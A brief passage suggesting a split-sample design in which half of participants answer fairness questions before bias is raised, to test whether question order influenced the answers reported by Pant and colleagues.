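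Half the participants should answer the questions about fairness before anyone mentions bias. If they bring up bias much less often than the other half, question order probably explains some of the answers Pant and colleagues received.
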